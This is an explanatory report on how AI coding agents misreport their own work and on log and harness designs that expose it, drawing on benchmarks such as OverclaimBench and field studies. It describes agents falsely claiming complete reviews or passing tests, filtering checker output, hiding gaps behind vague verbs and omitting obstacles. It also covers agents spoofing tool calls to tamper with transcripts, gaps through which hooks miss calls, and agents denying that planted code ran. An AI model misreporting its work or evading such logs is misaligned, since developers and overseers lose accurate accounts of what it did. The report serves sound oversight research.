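# Record-keeping designs that limit what AI agents can misreport about their own work

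## What records an agent leaves and how they can mislead

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools repeatedly, with little or no human input between steps. A programmer might ask one to repair a bug. The agent searches the code, opens and edits files, runs a command, reads the output and tries again, sometimes for hours, then sends a message about what it did. The programmer may read little else. If the work continues the next day, another agent may start from the same message or from notes the first one left in a file. Both the programmer and the second agent depend on the first agent's account of its own work.

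The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, passes its requests to the tools and returns the results. A tool call is one request together with its result, and a session is one continuous run from the first instruction to the final message. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the harness as a loop that calls the model and forwards its tool calls. The article separates this loop from the sandbox, where the model's code runs and its files change, and from the log of events.

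Agents need notes because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every file it opens and every command output uses some of it. Anthropic's developer documentation lists three ways to manage this limit. Compaction replaces the contents of the window with a summary. Tool-result clearing removes old results that the agent could fetch again, but keeps a record of the calls. Memory lets the agent write notes to outside storage and read them later, in the same session or another. Anthropic points out that the usual methods require irreversible decisions about what to keep, when it is hard to know which details later steps will need. An agent in its fifth hour may therefore be working from its own summary of the first four, and an agent in a new session may have only a summary to work from. A record that an agent uses to resume a predecessor's work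 is called a handoff note.

### The plan, the log and the self-report

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares three records that an agent's session leaves, using a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions. The agent writes the stated plan before it acts, either in prose ("I'll read the config, then update the handler") or in a task list that some harnesses provide. The harness writes the action log, which is the sequence of tool calls and results, during the work. The agent writes the self-report afterwards. The study looked at final messages, but progress notes and memory entries are also self-reports, because the agent is describing its own work in them.

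An agent can leave two different plans for the same session, a task list and a prose plan. In the 535 sessions that had both, they overlapped only weakly (an F1 score of 0.275, where 1 would be full agreement). Agents tended to write the task list early, in the terms of the user's request. They tended to write the prose plans later, after some reading, to cover the next few steps in the code.

The log can serve as a check on the other two records because it is the only one the agent does not write. But it still depends on the agent, which chooses the commands to run and so decides what there is to record. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which an agent ran a code checker and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining output showed that the tool had checked 236 files and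 applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." Later validation found a formatting error and showed that the checker can print the same summary line alongside error messages. The log accurately recorded the command's output, but the agent's filter had removed the relevant part.

### A constructed example

The following session is invented, but each part resembles cases in the literature. A developer asks an agent to update a function's 12 callers (the places in the code that use it) and run the tests. The agent makes 60 tool calls. It edits 8 of the callers and searches the test files for the function's name, but never runs the tests. In another edit, it removes a version of the function that cached its results. The agent then leaves this note: "All callers updated; tests pass. Dropped the cached version because it broke logout."

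| Claim in the note | What the action log holds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| All callers updated | Edits to 8 of 12 callers | False |
| Tests pass | Searches of the test files, no test run | False |
| Dropped the cached version | One edit that removes it | True |
| ...because it broke logout | No statement of any reason | True, and absent from the log |

Someone who reads only the note will merge a change that leaves four callers out of date, and will probably skip the tests. Someone who reads only the log can find both problems, but only by going through 60 calls and knowing that there should have been 12 edits. That reader also sees working code removed with no reason given, so a successor who cares about speed might well put the cache back and break logout again.

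These proportions are typical of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, which had a median of 59 actions and whose reports had a median of four claims. They define a report's omission rate as the share of logged actions that no claim refers to. Read generously, the note above covers the eight caller edits and the removal of the cache, which make up 9 of the 60 actions, so its omission rate is 85%. The omissions matter only if they include something that would change the reader's decision. A high rate alone is not a fault, because a report that omitted nothing would be about as long as the log, and nobody would read it.

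### Kinds of misreport

An overclaim is a statement that work was done which the agent's own action log contradicts, such as "All callers updated" when the log shows that some were not. The definition follows Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), who, in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents sets of files to review and used the tool calls to establish which files had reached the model. Their criterion does not depend on the agent's intent or the quality of the finished work. If an agent writes "Tests pass" without anyone having run the tests, that is an overclaim even if they pass when someone runs them later, because the agent reported a result that nobody had observed. A task can also fail without any overclaim. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, counts a final report as unsupported only when the records contradict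 it. If the builder reports truthfully on the tests it ran, a failure on tests it never saw does not count against the report.

Suppose the note had said only "Updated the callers in the billing module." That could be true, and the developer would still not know that four callers remained. This is an undisclosed gap, meaning unfinished work that the self-report neither mentions nor explicitly denies. Smyth and colleagues class both gaps and overclaims as misleading, unlike an admission such as "8 of 12 done, tests not run." Gaps are harder for designers to address than overclaims because they contain no false sentence for a checker to catch. Finding them requires a list of what the developer asked for, taken from a source other than the report. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims favours omission, so pressure against overclaims can produce gaps instead.

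A report can also list real actions but be wrong about their order or what caused what. One common ordering error is crediting a check to the wrong version. In an example from *AgentSWE*, an agent reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. In another, from Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix and declared the live service "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from the previous version, and the new one had not started.

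Wrong claims about the cause of a problem often begin as guesses. Yang and colleagues traced one through a session about silent audio playback. A delegated assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. The final report stated as fact that the component carries no audio data and produces complete silence, although no observation in the session had isolated it. A successor who believes the report will look for the fault only in that component.

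An agent's plan also seems to influence its report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced plan, log and report to sequences of six action types, such as reading, writing and executing, and checked whether the report's sequence fitted better inside the plan's or the log's. Reports tracked the log when agents had kept to their plans, but the further the work had departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan. The measure is coarse, since a report with four claims makes a very short sequence, and it concerns the implied order of work, not the truth of particular claims. Still, the result suggests that a successor should be most wary of a tidy report when the work strayed from the plan.

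In the last kind, a person or program later alters a record that was true when written. Suppose the agent in the example had written "8 of 12 callers updated, tests not run", and a later session shortened this to "callers updated" to save space in the notes file. This could happen without anyone meaning harm. Some systems already rewrite stored notes as routine maintenance. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and curates the stored memories, either automatically or after a person approves the changes. Some rewriting is also desirable. Yang and colleagues describe a status file that listed 14 pending tasks when there were ten, and the agent was right to correct it. Forbidding all corrections would preserve errors, so the practical aim is usually to allow corrections and keep the earlier text where a reader can find it.

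### Careless and deliberate misreporting

These definitions usefully omit intent, since logs are poor evidence of it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify breakdowns in 20,574 real coding sessions. In about 48% of the breakdowns that were inaccurate self-reports, the conversation did not reveal the root cause. The causes the paper distinguished included acting too early and losing earlier context, but not deceit, so the remaining cases do not show whether the agent intended to mislead either.

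Many false reports look careless. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a real session in which the agent reported "All tests pass" when its only test-related commands were text searches over the test files. They think the agent may well have believed what it reported. Smyth and colleagues gave the agents they tested no instruction to conceal anything and no secret to protect, whereas researchers studying strategic deception supply a motive.

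Some misreports may come from neither carelessness nor a plan to deceive. Training may reward a model for appearing to have finished its work, and this habit may persist without anything one would call a decision. Smyth and colleagues cite work by Greenblatt on agents that oversell incomplete work and so optimise for "apparent success". For someone designing a record, it is more useful to know how a misreport responds to a check than what the agent intended. A careless misreport disappears when the right evidence stands next to the claim, but a deliberate one, or one that training has shaped to the same effect, shifts to wherever the check does not reach.

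A simple remedy for the false "tests pass" is to have the harness fill in the test result from the last test command in the log. This prevents the error when the agent merely confused searching with testing, because the field then reads "no test run". But an agent trying to appear finished can run only the one test that passes, delete the tests that fail, or write and run a script that prints a success message. The harness then copies a real result into the record, and the reader is as misled as before.

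Some evidence suggests that models find such routes during training. Yang and colleagues point to Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to predict what tools would return. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge model (a language model acting as assessor) without making the predictions more accurate. Yang and colleagues expect a similar risk if developers train agents against an imperfect detector of false reports, because the agents may learn to evade it. Neither point shows that agents in ordinary use today do this often. A design that stops only careless misreports may still remove a large part of the problem, but a fall in careless errors would not prove that the record would stay accurate if an agent tried to work around it.

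### Five questions about any record

The designs in use or under study include records written by tools, append-only logs (which accept new entries but no changes to old ones), restricted write access, fields that separate evidence from narrative, and handoff notes written by one model and read by another. They differ in who writes the record, what source it is based on, who may change it, who reads it, and what anyone can check.

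The first two are easy to confuse. A harness that asks a model to summarise the log and then files the summary has in a sense written the record, but the words are still a model's. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, uses the term provenance origin for how a system produces its records and trace assurance for how those records are protected against modification. The two are independent, because a log that nobody can alter may still contain an overclaim, and an accurate log may later be changed if it is kept in a folder that the agent can write to.

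How much detail a record can include and which errors matter depend on who reads it. A developer about to merge the change in the example needs to know about the four callers. A successor also needs the remark about logout. An automated evaluator that gives credit for claims of success will give credit for the note's first sentence.

Wang and colleagues separate what happened in a run from what influenced its outcome and from what supports a claim. The searches of the test files happened, and they may have influenced the agent to write "tests pass", but they do not support that claim. The remark about logout is true, although nothing in the log supports it. Yang and colleagues note that a lack of support does not by itself make a claim false. A rule that deleted every unsupported sentence would remove the most useful one in the note. A successor can still test the remark by restoring the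 cached version and trying to log out, but not by reading the old log.

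## How often agents' reports depart from their work

No record design stops every kind of misreport, so designers need to know which kinds are common. The most detailed controlled evidence comes from OverclaimBench, a set of file-review tasks that Smyth and colleagues built to measure overclaims and undisclosed gaps. Studies of real coding sessions cover everyday use, but less precisely.

### Reviews that agents left incomplete

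The five tasks in OverclaimBench are to audit the security of a billing service with 100 source files, check 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off, review an infrastructure configuration, decide whether to release a payments service, and draw up a work plan from a software team's backlog of 519 documents. Smyth and colleagues ran eight proprietary models in their vendors' own command-line software and four open-weight models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. Each task's files fit in the context window of every proprietary model, so those agents didn't need to skip files for lack of room. The prompts asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

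To establish what an agent had read, the researchers first found every line that appeared in only one file, ignoring case, punctuation and spacing. A program then searched the results of the agent's tool calls for those lines. A file counted as touched if even one of its unique lines turned up, which is a lenient test. A filename in a directory listing did not count, but a line returned by a text search did, and so did anything read by a subagent (a second agent that the first starts to do part of the work). This step does not rely on a model's judgment.

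Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. A judge model classified each of these 774 incomplete runs using the agent's final message, any saved report, and the list of touched and untouched files. It found an explicit false claim of full coverage in 52.8% of them, an undisclosed gap in 27.5%, and an admission that the review was incomplete in 19.6%. The models differed a good deal, as the selected results show.

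| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Left the gap undisclosed | Claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 (41.0%) | 0 (0.0%) | 36 (59.0%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 (24.5%) | 1 (1.9%) | 39 (73.6%) |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 (24.4%) | 54 (65.9%) | 8 (9.8%) |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 (3.8%) | 31 (39.7%) | 44 (56.4%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 (17.5%) | 5 (8.8%) | 42 (73.7%) |
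| All twelve models | 774 | 152 (19.6%) | 213 (27.5%) | 409 (52.8%) |

Among incomplete runs, the share with misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. For someone designing a record, the types of misleading report matter as much as the total. A program that compared claims with the log could in principle have caught all 36 of Opus 5's misleading reports, because each contained a false claim. It would have missed 54 of Grok-4.6's 62, which were undisclosed gaps.

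Because a judge model sorted the reports into these categories, Smyth and colleagues collected eight verdicts on each incomplete run. All eight agreed in 91.1% of cases, and most of the disagreement was over whether a report had overclaimed or only omitted something. This agreement shows that the judge is consistent, but not that a person would reach the same verdicts.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material falsely claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported having read them all in full. The lenient counting rule does not count a run as an overclaim if the agent touched every file, even though the agent saw less than half of the lines in 17.8% of those runs.

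The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each set of files, such as a billing service that stores full card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects in 58.2% of checks, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew there was more to check. Unread material, not the false claim itself, accounts for most of the difference, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and only 1.8% of the others. The false claim does harm by removing the reader's reason to open the remaining files.

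Every prompt asked for the scope of the review, so asking is evidently not enough to get an honest account. It may still help, and testing prompts without the request would show how much. When agents were required to divide the reading among subagents, they covered more of it, but most of their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

These percentages do not apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by trial against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. They made the collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. Results also varied widely among the five tasks, all of which are reviews. An agent that fixes one bug and runs one test has much less opportunity to skip part of the job without mentioning it.

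### What reports leave out of ordinary sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied sessions that developers had run for their own purposes. Two of their measures concern how much of the work a report conveys. The omission rate is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. Its mean over 5,115 sessions was 0.906, so on average reports referred to about one action in eleven. For the second measure, recoverability, a model read only the report and listed the types of action it implied, with an instruction not to add steps that a competent agent would probably have taken. A program then scored the list against the log. The score, again an F1, is high only if most of the listed actions occurred and the list includes most of the actions that occurred. The mean score was 0.202.

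Both results are less damning than they sound, because they follow largely from how short the reports are relative to the work. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions (the medians) has an omission rate of at least 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. (A generous reading credited the constructed note about the 12 callers with nine actions. Under this stricter rule it would get two, one for the callers and one for the cache.) Recoverability is limited in a similar way. If the model lists four actions and all four are right, the F1 score is 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or about 0.13, close to the study's median of 0.143.

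Most omission is therefore ordinary summarizing. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so it does little to distinguish good sessions from bad ones. The measure also counts an omitted directory listing the same as an omitted test failure. It shows how little a successor can reconstruct from the final message, which is a reason to keep the log available, but it is not evidence that agents are hiding things.

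The study's third measure, drift, underlies the finding that reports resemble the plan more as the work departs from it. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two of the action-type sequences share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / (steps in the plan)

drift = LCS(report, plan) / (steps in the report) − LCS(report, log) / (steps in the report)

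Suppose an agent plans to read, write and execute. It reads and writes but never executes, then reports that it wrote and executed. One of the three planned steps is missing from the log, so divergence is 0.33. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so drift is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5.

Across 2,327 sessions the median drift was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But drift rose with divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.55, and the relationship held after the researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences. Some of this correlation follows from the definitions. Drift can be positive only when the agent has departed from its plan, because if every planned step occurs in the log in the planned order, any part of the report that fits the plan must also fit the log. A useful control would be to pair each plan and log with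 a report from an unrelated session and see how much of the correlation remains. Until someone does this, the correlation is weak evidence about how agents write their reports.

The action types are also too broad to catch some of the worst errors. The agent that reported passing tests after only searching the test files ran those searches as shell commands, so they had the same type, "execute", as a real test run.

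### A judge model that was too lenient

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked whether the claims in reports were true, which none of these measures establishes. They matched claims to the log by simple rules where they could, for example when a claim named a file, and gave the rest to a judge model. Across both methods, 35.3% of claims lacked support.

They then tested the judge by having a person check 99 of the claims it had decided, without seeing its verdicts. Like the judge, the person decided whether an action in the log supported each claim. The person and the model agreed on 56% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.185, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The errors mostly favoured the agent, as the judge accepted 37 claims that the person rejected and rejected only seven that the person accepted.

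The paper therefore reports the 35.3% without drawing a conclusion from it, though Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call it a lower bound because of the direction of the errors. That is plausible, but the 99 claims all came from the roughly half that the rules could not classify, and the researchers sampled them by verdict category, so the sample's error rate can't be applied directly to correct the overall figure.

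The failed check may be more useful to a designer than the rate would have been. A judge like this one, used in a harness to verify handoff notes, would have approved more than half of the claims in this sample that the human reader rejected. The judge in OverclaimBench had an easier task, because a program had already listed the files the agent had touched and the model only had to compare that list with the wording of the report.

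### What developers notice in everyday use

Tang and colleagues counted breakdowns that a developer visibly objected to. They found 16,118 in 20,574 sessions, and 22.58% of these breakdowns involved an inaccurate self-report, usually a premature claim that something was finished or working. That percentage can't be converted into a share of all sessions or reports. The count also leaves out false reports that developers believed, because they had no reason to object to them.

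Agents seldom correct their misreports unprompted. Among all breakdowns with a visible resolution, including those unrelated to reports, the agent corrected itself without a complaint in 2.99% and only after the developer pushed back in 91.49%. A successor agent reading a handoff note would struggle to push back, since it did not see the work and may have nothing to compare the note with.

From February 2025 to April 2026, the overall rate of breakdowns fell, but inaccurate self-reports grew as a share of breakdowns. This growth may partly reflect a shift toward command-line sessions, which became more common in the later months. Inaccurate self-reports make up 26.66% of breakdowns in command-line sessions, compared with 20.36% in code editors. Within either group alone, the increase in their share was not statistically significant.

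The field studies are not independent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took all their sessions from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset from open-source developers, and Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of theirs from it. Developers who agree to publish their sessions may well differ from those working on private code.

The rate also depends heavily on what is counted as misreporting. In a 2026 measurement on 8,600 real sessions, a judge model flagged overselling as severe only if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. By that definition, 1.8% of the *SWE-chat* sessions had severe overselling. The much higher rates in OverclaimBench are compatible with this result because its tasks were long and it counted every skipped file.

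### Explanations from training

Smyth and colleagues propose two explanations for their findings but do not test either. Both start from the training that follows a model's initial learning from text, in which developers have the model attempt tasks and reward the attempts that score well.

One explanation for false reports is that the grader cannot tell whether the agent did the work. A convincing report then gets as much reward as a finished job, and a report that admits a gap may get less than one that hides it. The problem is worse when the agent receives a single score for a whole session, because a false sentence in a high-scoring session receives the same reinforcement as everything else in it. The other explanation is that the training tasks are so easy that agents always do what they report, so even a competent grader never has a false report to penalise. The model may have learned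 to finish tasks or only to say that it has, and nobody can tell which until it faces a longer task that takes much more work to finish.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. If graders cannot see the work, developers should show them the log. If the training tasks are too easy, better graders will not help until agents also train on tasks they sometimes leave unfinished.

Some evidence supports the first account. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. It reported that this reduced false claims of the kind o3 had made.

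OverclaimBench included three GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI released after this change. They claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 93.6%. One would expect a fair number of admissions if the training had carried over to these tasks, but the three models made 14 in 219 incomplete runs, compared with 51 in 189 for the three Claude models. This does not show that the training failed at its original purpose, since o3 did not take the same tests and the vendors' models differ in many other ways. The OverclaimBench tasks were also long but possible, and a model could learn to admit that a tool is broken without learning to admit that it stopped reading early.

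Giving graders access to the log may not fully solve the problem either. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of spoofed tool calls. This was an extreme case, but it shows that agents can tamper with the log when they expect someone to check it.

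### What vendors report about newer models

AI developers have started to track false reports themselves. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards (documents describing a model's tests and risks) for its Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned coding behaviours in its card for GPT-5.6. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI also disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data. Case reports like these show that models sometimes misreport their work, but they don't measure how often.

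The newest cards do not suggest that the problem is going away. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. The finding does not include a rate. Anthropic describes its Mythos 5.1 model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because it more often follows system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false. This differs from the failings in OverclaimBench, where nobody asked for a false statement.

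A model that does well on a related test still needs its reports checked. The startup Gray Swan measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system to score well without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. But GPT-6.2 Astra is also one of the two models that OpenAI found more likely to leave obstacles out of their reports.

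### The errors a record has to address

About a third of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted assert an outcome, such as "the bug is fixed", which a log of actions often cannot confirm directly. Even when a claim names a specific action, the log may not show it. One agent reported pushing its changes to the shared repository, but the last relevant command in the log only displayed their status. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code) when it had only inspected the results of an automated test run. For each claim of an outcome or action, a record needs a pointer to the command that performed or verified it, or a visible blank if there is none.

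Checking a claim about quantity or scope requires a total to compare it with. In the release check, Claude Opus 5 reported reading all 221 modules and added that this was "not a sample". It had not opened 46 of them, and one of those contained the defect it missed. A program can use the log to count the files an agent opened and compare that number with a total from the request or the file system.

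When agents don't disclose that they skipped part of a task, they often describe the work with a verb that obscures the gap. In its report on the same release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs after opening only 21. A checker that tests whether each sentence is true will approve the first report and may well approve the second. A list of unopened files beside each report would reveal both gaps, whatever verb the agent used.

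Obstacles that the agent encountered but left out of its report, as in OpenAI's finding on GPT-6.2, are easier to recover. The log normally already contains failed commands and timeouts, and the harness can copy them into the record without relying on the agent to mention them. A filter like the one that reduced a code checker's output to a reassuring line would still keep these failures out of the record.

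Removing free text from the record would guard against all of these, but it would also lose the best disclosures in OverclaimBench. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 gave the number of proofs it had read line by line in each folder and wrote, "The 113 unread carried/ proofs are the main gap in what I'm telling you." A program could have counted the unread proofs, but it would not have identified them as the gap the reader should worry about most.

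Some errors don't show up in a log. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one flawed proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where it certified the proof, the model had restated the faulty step in its correct, familiar form without marking the change, and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. They suspect that the model recognised a standard argument and reconstructed it from memory. A field filled from the log would confirm that the agent opened the file and received every line, but someone would have to reread the proof to find the error.

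## Letting the tools write the record

Researchers used the action log to expose most of the false reports described so far. A designer can show the same entries to the developer or successor who relies on the report.

### How a harness records a tool call

Many harnesses let developers attach small programs, called hooks, that run at fixed points in a session, such as just before and after each tool call. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a format for logs that hooks can write. Both work at the software company JFrog, and their paper describes the design but reports no results from using it.

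The log opens with a session identifier, the name and version of the harness and, if known, both the model requested and the model that actually ran. A timeline of events follows. When the model calls a tool, the harness writes the first event before it runs anything, so a command that hangs or crashes still leaves a trace. This event holds the time, the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier for the call. For a call that writes to a file, the harness also stores a hash of the file, which is a short code calculated from the contents that changes if they change.

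The harness then runs the tool and writes a second event with the same call identifier, the new time, and either the result or the file's new hash. Most command-line programs also return an exit code, a number that is zero by convention when the program succeeds. Kainan and Hershman's format has no separate field for the exit code, so a designer has to store it with the result or in one of the extra fields the format allows.

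In the constructed example, the agent searched the test files and then reported that the tests passed. If the function were named `get_user`, the entry for one of its searches might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes.

| Field | Event before the call | Event after the call |
|---|---|---|
| `sessionId` | s-0412 | s-0412 |
| `eventId` | evt_75 | evt_76 |
| `event` | preToolUse | postToolUse |
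| `ts` (time) | 2026-10-05T14:22:07Z | 2026-10-05T14:22:08Z |
| `tool_name` | Bash | Bash |
| `tool_use_id` | call_38 | call_38 |
| `tool_input` | `grep -n get_user tests/test_auth.py` | |
| `tool_result` | | Line 14: `user = get_user(7)`; exit code 0 |
| `path_hashes` | tests/test_auth.py: 4be1… | tests/test_auth.py: 4be1… |

The search program `grep` returns an exit code of zero, which normally means success, whenever it finds a match. A harness that filled in a "tests" field from the last command to mention the tests folder would therefore record a success even if that command was a `grep` search that found a match and no tests had run. To avoid this, the harness needs a list of the commands that run tests, and someone has to write that list for each project.

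The two hashes match, so the search left the test file unchanged. They would differ in the entry for the edit that removed the cached function. Hashes also help when an agent attributes a check to the wrong version of its work. If the harness hashes the program's files at each test run, anyone can compare those hashes with hashes of the delivered files and see whether the last result came from an earlier version.

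Kainan and Hershman's sample log happens to show how much a hash can add. An agent writes a new file and replies that it has added a limit on how often clients may call a service, but the hash stored for the file is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. This is presumably a placeholder, since the samples do not come from a real deployment, but in a real log it would mean that the agent had described code it never saved. The sample also contains a request to read the development guidelines with no matching second event. A reader can't tell whether the guidelines reached the model, so a program that reads such logs should treat a call without a result as unfinished.

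### Claims the log can and cannot settle

Records written this way work well against false claims about actions. If the harness compiles the list of commands, the agent cannot add a test run that never happened or record a status check as a push to the shared repository. In the constructed session, the list would show that no tests had run, but the developer would still need the total of 12 callers to notice that four were missing.

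Outcomes are harder to establish from a log than actions. The log can show that the agent edited eight callers, but not that the edited code works. A logged test run gives some evidence that it does, but only for the behavior the tests cover.

A log can record an agent's reasons without verifying them. Kainan and Hershman's format includes events for the agent's replies and for whatever reasoning the harness can capture. Suppose the agent writes "the cached version breaks logout" shortly before removing that version. The harness stores the sentence with a timestamp, so a successor can see that the agent gave this reason before it acted. That is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, which might be a rationalisation. But the log shows only that the model produced the sentence, and logout may have been working all along.

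A log also cannot establish what an agent understood, since agents in OverclaimBench missed some planted defects even after receiving every relevant line. Field names should therefore describe what the harness recorded, such as "opened" or "lines returned", rather than use "reviewed", which implies something about the agent's thinking that nobody has checked.

### Calls that never reach the log

A hook runs only for the tools it is attached to. An example in OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex attaches a hook only to the shell tool, which suits its purpose of checking shell commands against a policy. But a log built by copying the example would omit every call to other tools.

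Some tools may have no hook. According to *Codex hook enforcement gap*, a software developer's design note, the Codex hooks available in late April 2026 could intercept shell commands, file patches and calls to outside tools connected through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, but not web searches or the file-reading tool. OpenAI may have closed this gap since. While it existed, a log built on those hooks would have omitted any files an agent opened with the reading tool, and a program comparing the agent's reports with the log would have flagged truthful claims about reading them as false.

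Claude Code triggers one event after a successful tool call and another after a failed one, according to little-loops' *Hooks reference*. A designer who logs only the first event will have no record of failed calls, and readers need that record when an agent leaves obstacles out of its report.

Hooks can also fail silently. Agentic Software Engineering, an online guide, describes them as "fail-open", meaning that the agent carries on if a hook crashes or times out. This is reasonable for keeping work moving, but a call that the hook failed to log then looks the same as a call that never happened. The guide adds that multiple hooks run in parallel, independently of one another, and Anthropic's documentation says that a hook can replace a tool's output before the model sees it. A logging hook could therefore store the original output while the model works from the replacement, and an accurate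 report of what the model saw would appear to contradict the log. The safest course is to record both versions.

Kainan and Hershman mention two other places to capture calls. The collecting program can read the harness's own transcript, or a proxy between the harness and the services it calls can record what passes through. Either would help recover calls that a failed hook misses, and comparing two sources would show where records are missing. Each source still contains only the calls that reach it, so they recommend that a missing record block a change, just as a failed check would.

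Records of the work an agent delegates are easy to lose. Smyth and colleagues found that the coding tools they tested store subagents' activity in different ways, and they had to gather those separate records before they could count which files a run had touched. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of its 100 runs when it wasn't told whether to do so. Without the subagents' logs, the only record of the delegated work would be the request to each subagent and its reply, which is another self-report. The main agent may pass that reply on to the user. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

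The information needed to join these logs often exists. *Event reference*, an unofficial description of Claude Code's hooks, lists a session identifier, the transcript's location and an optional agent identifier among the data a hook receives before a call. Kainan and Hershman's format has an optional field for the parent session. A designer who expects delegation should make both optional fields compulsory, because otherwise the log may not connect a subagent's edits to the task.

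Fabricated entries, like the spoofed tool calls that METR found in transcripts from the July 2026 OpenAI incident, are a worse problem than missing ones. The harness should therefore create each entry from a call it has actually executed, and never by searching the model's text for something that resembles a call or a result. Text from the model can sit in the same log if the harness assigns the label that marks it as such. (Whether an agent can alter genuine entries afterwards depends on who has write access to the log.)

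The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Kainan and Hershman caution that the requirement does not automatically cover a tool used to develop another product. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

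### Effects that no command names

Even a complete log of actions contains only what the agent requested and what came back. One command can start a script that changes hundreds of files, and the script's output may not mention any of them. The agent may not know about the changes either, in which case asking it for a more honest report would not help.

A command can have effects that its text doesn't show. One example involves a security weakness called module shadowing. Python programs load shared code from files called modules. Python may search the current folder before its own library, and in that case a local file replaces a library module of the same name. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) put one such file in a folder and asked agents to do a simple data-processing task there. The file passed on all the functions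 of the real module, so the task worked normally, but it also wrote a marker file to disk as a harmless stand-in for malicious code.

Fifteen models attempted each of two versions of the task three times, for 90 trials. In one version, the planted file replaced a module that code for the task would usually load by name. In the other, it replaced a module that a different library loads on its own. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file creation, change, deletion and renaming in the folder and at the marker's location. Yang, Lu and colleagues counted the planted code as having run only if both the monitor's records and the agent's command history confirmed it.

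The planted code ran in 62 trials, 23 of the first version and 39 of the second. Agents explicitly loaded the module in only eight of the second version's 45 trials. In most of the others, a person reading the commands could have suspected something only if they knew which library loads which module.

Only 13 of the 62 final reports mentioned the security issue, and three of those denied that the planted code had run. The monitor had recorded two executions in one of these three trials, six in another and 19 in the third. The agent in the third trial, running GLM-5.3, claimed the file had never run.

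Some of this may not have been concealment. An agent that never noticed the file had nothing to disclose, and the three that denied an execution may have believed their precautions had worked. Still, in 46 of the 62 trials the agent had voiced some awareness of the risk during its work, and in 28 it had explicitly identified the mechanism. Many reports therefore left out a danger the agent had already described, and readers would not have known to look for it.

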